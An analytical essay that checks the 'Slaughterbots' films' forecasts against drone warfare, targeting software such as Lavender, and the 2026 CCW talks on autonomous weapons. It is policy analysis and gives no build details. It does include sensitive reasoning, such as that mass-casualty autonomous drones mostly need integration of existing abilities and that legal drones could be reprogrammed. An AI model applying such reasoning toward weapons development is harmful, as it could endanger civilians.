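Assassins have had less success. In August 2018 two drones exploded near the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade in Caracas, injuring several soldiers but not him. In November 2021 drones carrying explosives attacked the Baghdad home of the Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who also survived. No group claimed the Baghdad attack, which makes it somewhat like the anonymous attacks in the film. Neither attack needed a drone that could recognise its target, because the attackers knew where he would be.

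A state carried out the most sophisticated operation with smuggled drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from inside Russia against air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. The attack looks like a small version of the shipping container scenario in Russell's essay, since it bypassed the border and surprised the defenders. But the targets were parked aircraft, and preparations took a year and a half. According to Zelensky, each drone also had its own operator, so the drones were not scalable weapons in Russell's sense.

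Claim 7 is that the weapons will spread to terrorists, criminals and unknown attackers. This has *partly happened*. Cheap killing drones have spread to all three groups, but there is no reliable account of any such group using one that selects human targets on its own.

### Faces and profiles

No confirmed killing has involved a drone that recognised its victim's face, although the technology is for sale. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell said that the makers of the Turkish Kargu drone advertised face recognition.

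The nearest case involved a remote-controlled machine gun rather than a drone. It killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in his car in November 2020. An Iranian commander said that the gun had used artificial intelligence and aimed at the scientist's face, sparing his wife beside him. The *New York Times* later reported that a human sniper had fired it by satellite link, with software to correct for the delay and the car's movement.

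There is better evidence that attackers have used software to select people by profile. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, and aircraft then dropped ordinary bombs. The army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants and said its systems only helped human analysts.

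If the officers' account is right, the list in Gaza was closer to the film's idea than anything a drone has done. The pilots in Kherson used a much cruder rule, which selects people by location and needs no database. A Telegram post about their "red zone" read "any movement is a target". Claim 8, that attackers will pick victims by identity or profile, has therefore *partly happened*, though people still approved or carried out the attacks and the face-recognising drone remains fiction.

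### Would mass killing need new technology?

Choussat argues that the shortage of autonomous drones on the battlefield is misleading. Software struggles in battle because it must tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately could ignore those problems. Existing drones can already navigate indoors and follow people, so in his view the remaining work is mostly to combine these abilities in a small, cheap machine. He thinks ethics and more pressing military needs are delaying the weapon more than engineering problems are.

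Choussat is right that killing indiscriminately is easier than fighting a war, which weakens any argument that the danger must be distant because armies still rely on pilots. But the work he calls "mostly integration" can take years. Russell said much the same in 2017, when he told Crowder that the weapon needed a good engineering effort but no research breakthrough. Nine years later, nobody has shown one complete weapon working, let alone tens of thousands. Choussat himself accepts that such swarms may take 5, 10 or 15 years to become available to everyone.

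A more serious difficulty is that the attacker needs both the wish to massacre civilians and the factories to build the drones. Choussat concedes that most countries have no reason to build these weapons. Terrorists may want them but have no factories, and a state with factories usually already has missiles and bombs, and an enemy that can retaliate. He answers that weaker states might want the drones as a deterrent, or might supply them to terrorists. That could happen, and it would be the most plausible way for a group that wants to massacre civilians to get the drones.

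Kherson is the best available test of his argument, because Russia had nearly everything it requires: a large drone industry, a city within range and commanders willing to attack civilians for more than two years. Those commanders used human-piloted drones and killed hundreds of people. They apparently aimed to drive the population out rather than kill everyone, so Kherson does not prove that they could not have carried out a massacre. But it suggests that even a government willing to commit such crimes had little use for the weapon in the film.

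## Did governments agree to a ban?

Nine years after the first film, no treaty bans autonomous weapons, and governments have not begun to negotiate one. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two more years writing a text that may not be legally binding.

### How one country can stop the talks

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework for separate agreements called protocols, each about one kind of weapon. It has five so far, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold's reports appear in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger rules.

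To create a new protocol, the members first have to agree on its text by consensus, meaning that none of them objects. Each government then decides whether to join, and the protocol binds only those that do. Campaigners' model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

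A country that dislikes a protocol could therefore stay out of it. Under the consensus rule, it can also stop the others from writing rules for themselves, and can even hold up the meeting. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the others restricted observers, so the members met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

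Supporters of a treaty put up with this because the countries that build the most advanced weapons belong to the CCW. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions wrote their own treaties outside it, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

### From the first film to the 2026 deadline

States held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Russell showed the 2017 film at the group's first meeting. That meeting had no power to ban anything and ended with a plan to meet again.

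The sequel came out two weeks before the December 2021 review conference. By then it had little chance of influencing the result, as the expert group had already failed to agree on a report for the conference (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, 2021). The conference extended the group's work but did not open negotiations.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Expectations then fell, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the deadline as one for starting negotiations.

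Meanwhile, supporters took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. In 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that mainly requested a report from Guterres. On 29 October 2026 the same committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. Supporters had kept their majority while asking for much more, but the United States, which had voted for the 2023 text, voted against this one, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, while China abstained.

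Some of the opposition was about where to hold the talks. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 debate, one delegation objected that the resolution would undermine the expert group, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject.

### The Seventh Review Conference

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a future text. As summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, these require autonomous weapons to operate under a responsible human chain of command, with limits on their targets, area and time of operation, and bar anyone from transferring responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the elements mostly restated existing law. They did not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the measure advocated in the 2021 film.

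The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three main proposals. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding text.

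| | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally behind closed doors. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

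*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed over the last two days. On Friday evening the majority began to make concessions, and the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft contained only a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone, and the text said that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

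So the majority had given up its demand for a binding treaty before the argument over "negotiate" was settled. A Brazilian diplomat explained to Politico that the countries seeking rules were afraid of leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

Accounts differ on how much the United States was responsible for this. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. The accounts are compatible, since the text the Americans wanted was non-binding. Because Russia refused first, nobody found out whether the United States would have vetoed a treaty by itself.

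The Americans explained their opposition to binding rules in a working paper on 4 November, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises. They argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. They also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

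Russia's reasons are harder to establish. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, does not name the countries that objected or give their reasons.

Under that document, the expert group must write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so Russia can block that recommendation too. Still, this goes further than the group's previous instructions, from 2023, which were to write only elements of a text. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward", according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

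Campaigners were angry. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere" and said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". The drone in Zaporizhzhia did kill civilians, but it was not searching for people, so the statement uses the Institute's own word very loosely.

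### Russell's forecasts

Russell told Crowder in December 2017 that a ban within ten years was less likely than not. He thought some weaker, informal restraint was more likely, and he expected Russia to be the main obstacle.

The ten years end in December 2027, and the CCW cannot produce a ban by then because its members will hear only a progress report in November 2027. A group of countries could write a treaty outside the CCW, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the *Guardian* that such treaties can take as little as 15 months. But even if they had started the day after the conference, they would not have finished before February 2028. Russell's pessimism was justified, although a single outcome can't show whether he had the odds right.

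He was also right about Russia, which did more than any other country to obstruct the 2026 conference. He was less accurate about informal restraint. More than 50 countries have endorsed a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, the September elements add some detail, and Ukraine's defence ministry has its own rule against fully autonomous operation. None of this stopped the attack in Zaporizhzhia. If anything has held back autonomous weapons so far, it is more likely the success of piloted drones than any shared sense of what is forbidden.

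Claim 9 was that governments had a short time to ban the weapons and would probably let it pass. This has *partly happened*. Nine years have gone by without a ban, and armies now have drones that choose their own targets, so it is too late to ban such weapons before their first use, as governments did with blinding lasers. But the palm-sized assassin drone in Russell's film still doesn't exist, and governments could still ban it in advance. The warning that "the window to act is closing fast" was too urgent for that weapon.

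### Would a ban work?

Scharre thought a treaty would not stop the film's villains, because terrorists do not sign treaties and can improvise their own weapons. This objection has grown stronger since 2017, as homemade attack drones have become common.

Russell answered by pointing to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. A skilled chemist can still make a little nerve agent, but no company sells it by the tonne. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise aim to stop mass production. But Syria joined the convention in 2013, and its forces used chemical weapons again afterwards. Inspectors also have something definite to look for in a chemical plant, whereas a legal drone with terminal guidance and an illegal one that picks its own target may differ only in their software. A government could therefore stockpile permitted drones and change their code when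 a war began.

Scharre's second objection was that a treaty against indiscriminate weapons might leave the film's drones legal. The drones are fairly discriminate, since they kill the people their owners choose and spare those nearby. The Red Cross proposal avoids this problem by banning autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate. But the September elements, the text states are now supposed to build on, omit that ban, so Scharre's objection applies to them.

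Ukraine has the best argument for keeping autonomous drones. It is defending itself against a larger army, autonomy helps its drones get past Russian jamming, and it has no reason to trust Russia to obey a treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which also border Russia, drew the same conclusion about landmines and have left the 1997 treaty banning them. Even so, the *Guardian* listed Ukraine among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

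A narrower ban might suit Ukraine. It would cover only small autonomous weapons made to kill people, so armies could keep autonomous drones that attack tanks, radars and other drones. Inspectors could check a weapon's size and explosive charge much more easily than its software. Armies would lose little by giving up three-gram charges, and the ban would prohibit the weapon best suited to Russell's shipping container scenario.

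The size limit is hard to set. A limit that covered only palm-sized drones would leave out the FPV drone, which causes most of Russia's losses. A higher limit would bar Ukraine from building FPV drones that find Russian infantry by themselves, probably the use of autonomy that would help Ukraine most. A treaty with the low limit would be modest, but military powers would have the least reason to refuse it.

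### Did the films change any government's mind?

There is no good evidence that the films persuaded governments to support a ban. The most suggestive coincidence is that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for one in the week of the first screening, bringing the campaign's count to 22. But Brazil and Iraq spoke on the same day Russell showed the film, and diplomats usually arrive with statements their ministries have already approved.

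Support for binding rules has grown a great deal since then, and the campaign counted 98 countries in favor in 2026. The two totals measure different things, since a country can want a binding agreement without wanting a complete ban. The war in Ukraine and the Red Cross's 2021 call for new law may have contributed to the growth. The sequel took its own proposal from the Red Cross.

The countries that could block a treaty did not move toward the ban the films promoted. Russia's ambassador dismissed the first film as being about the distant future, and Russia was still refusing to negotiate a treaty nine years later. The United States became more hostile to one.

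The Swiss government used the film's figure for the explosive charge in a 2018 test, so it apparently took the film seriously enough to check part of it. But Switzerland was not among the seven countries that proposed a protocol eight years later.
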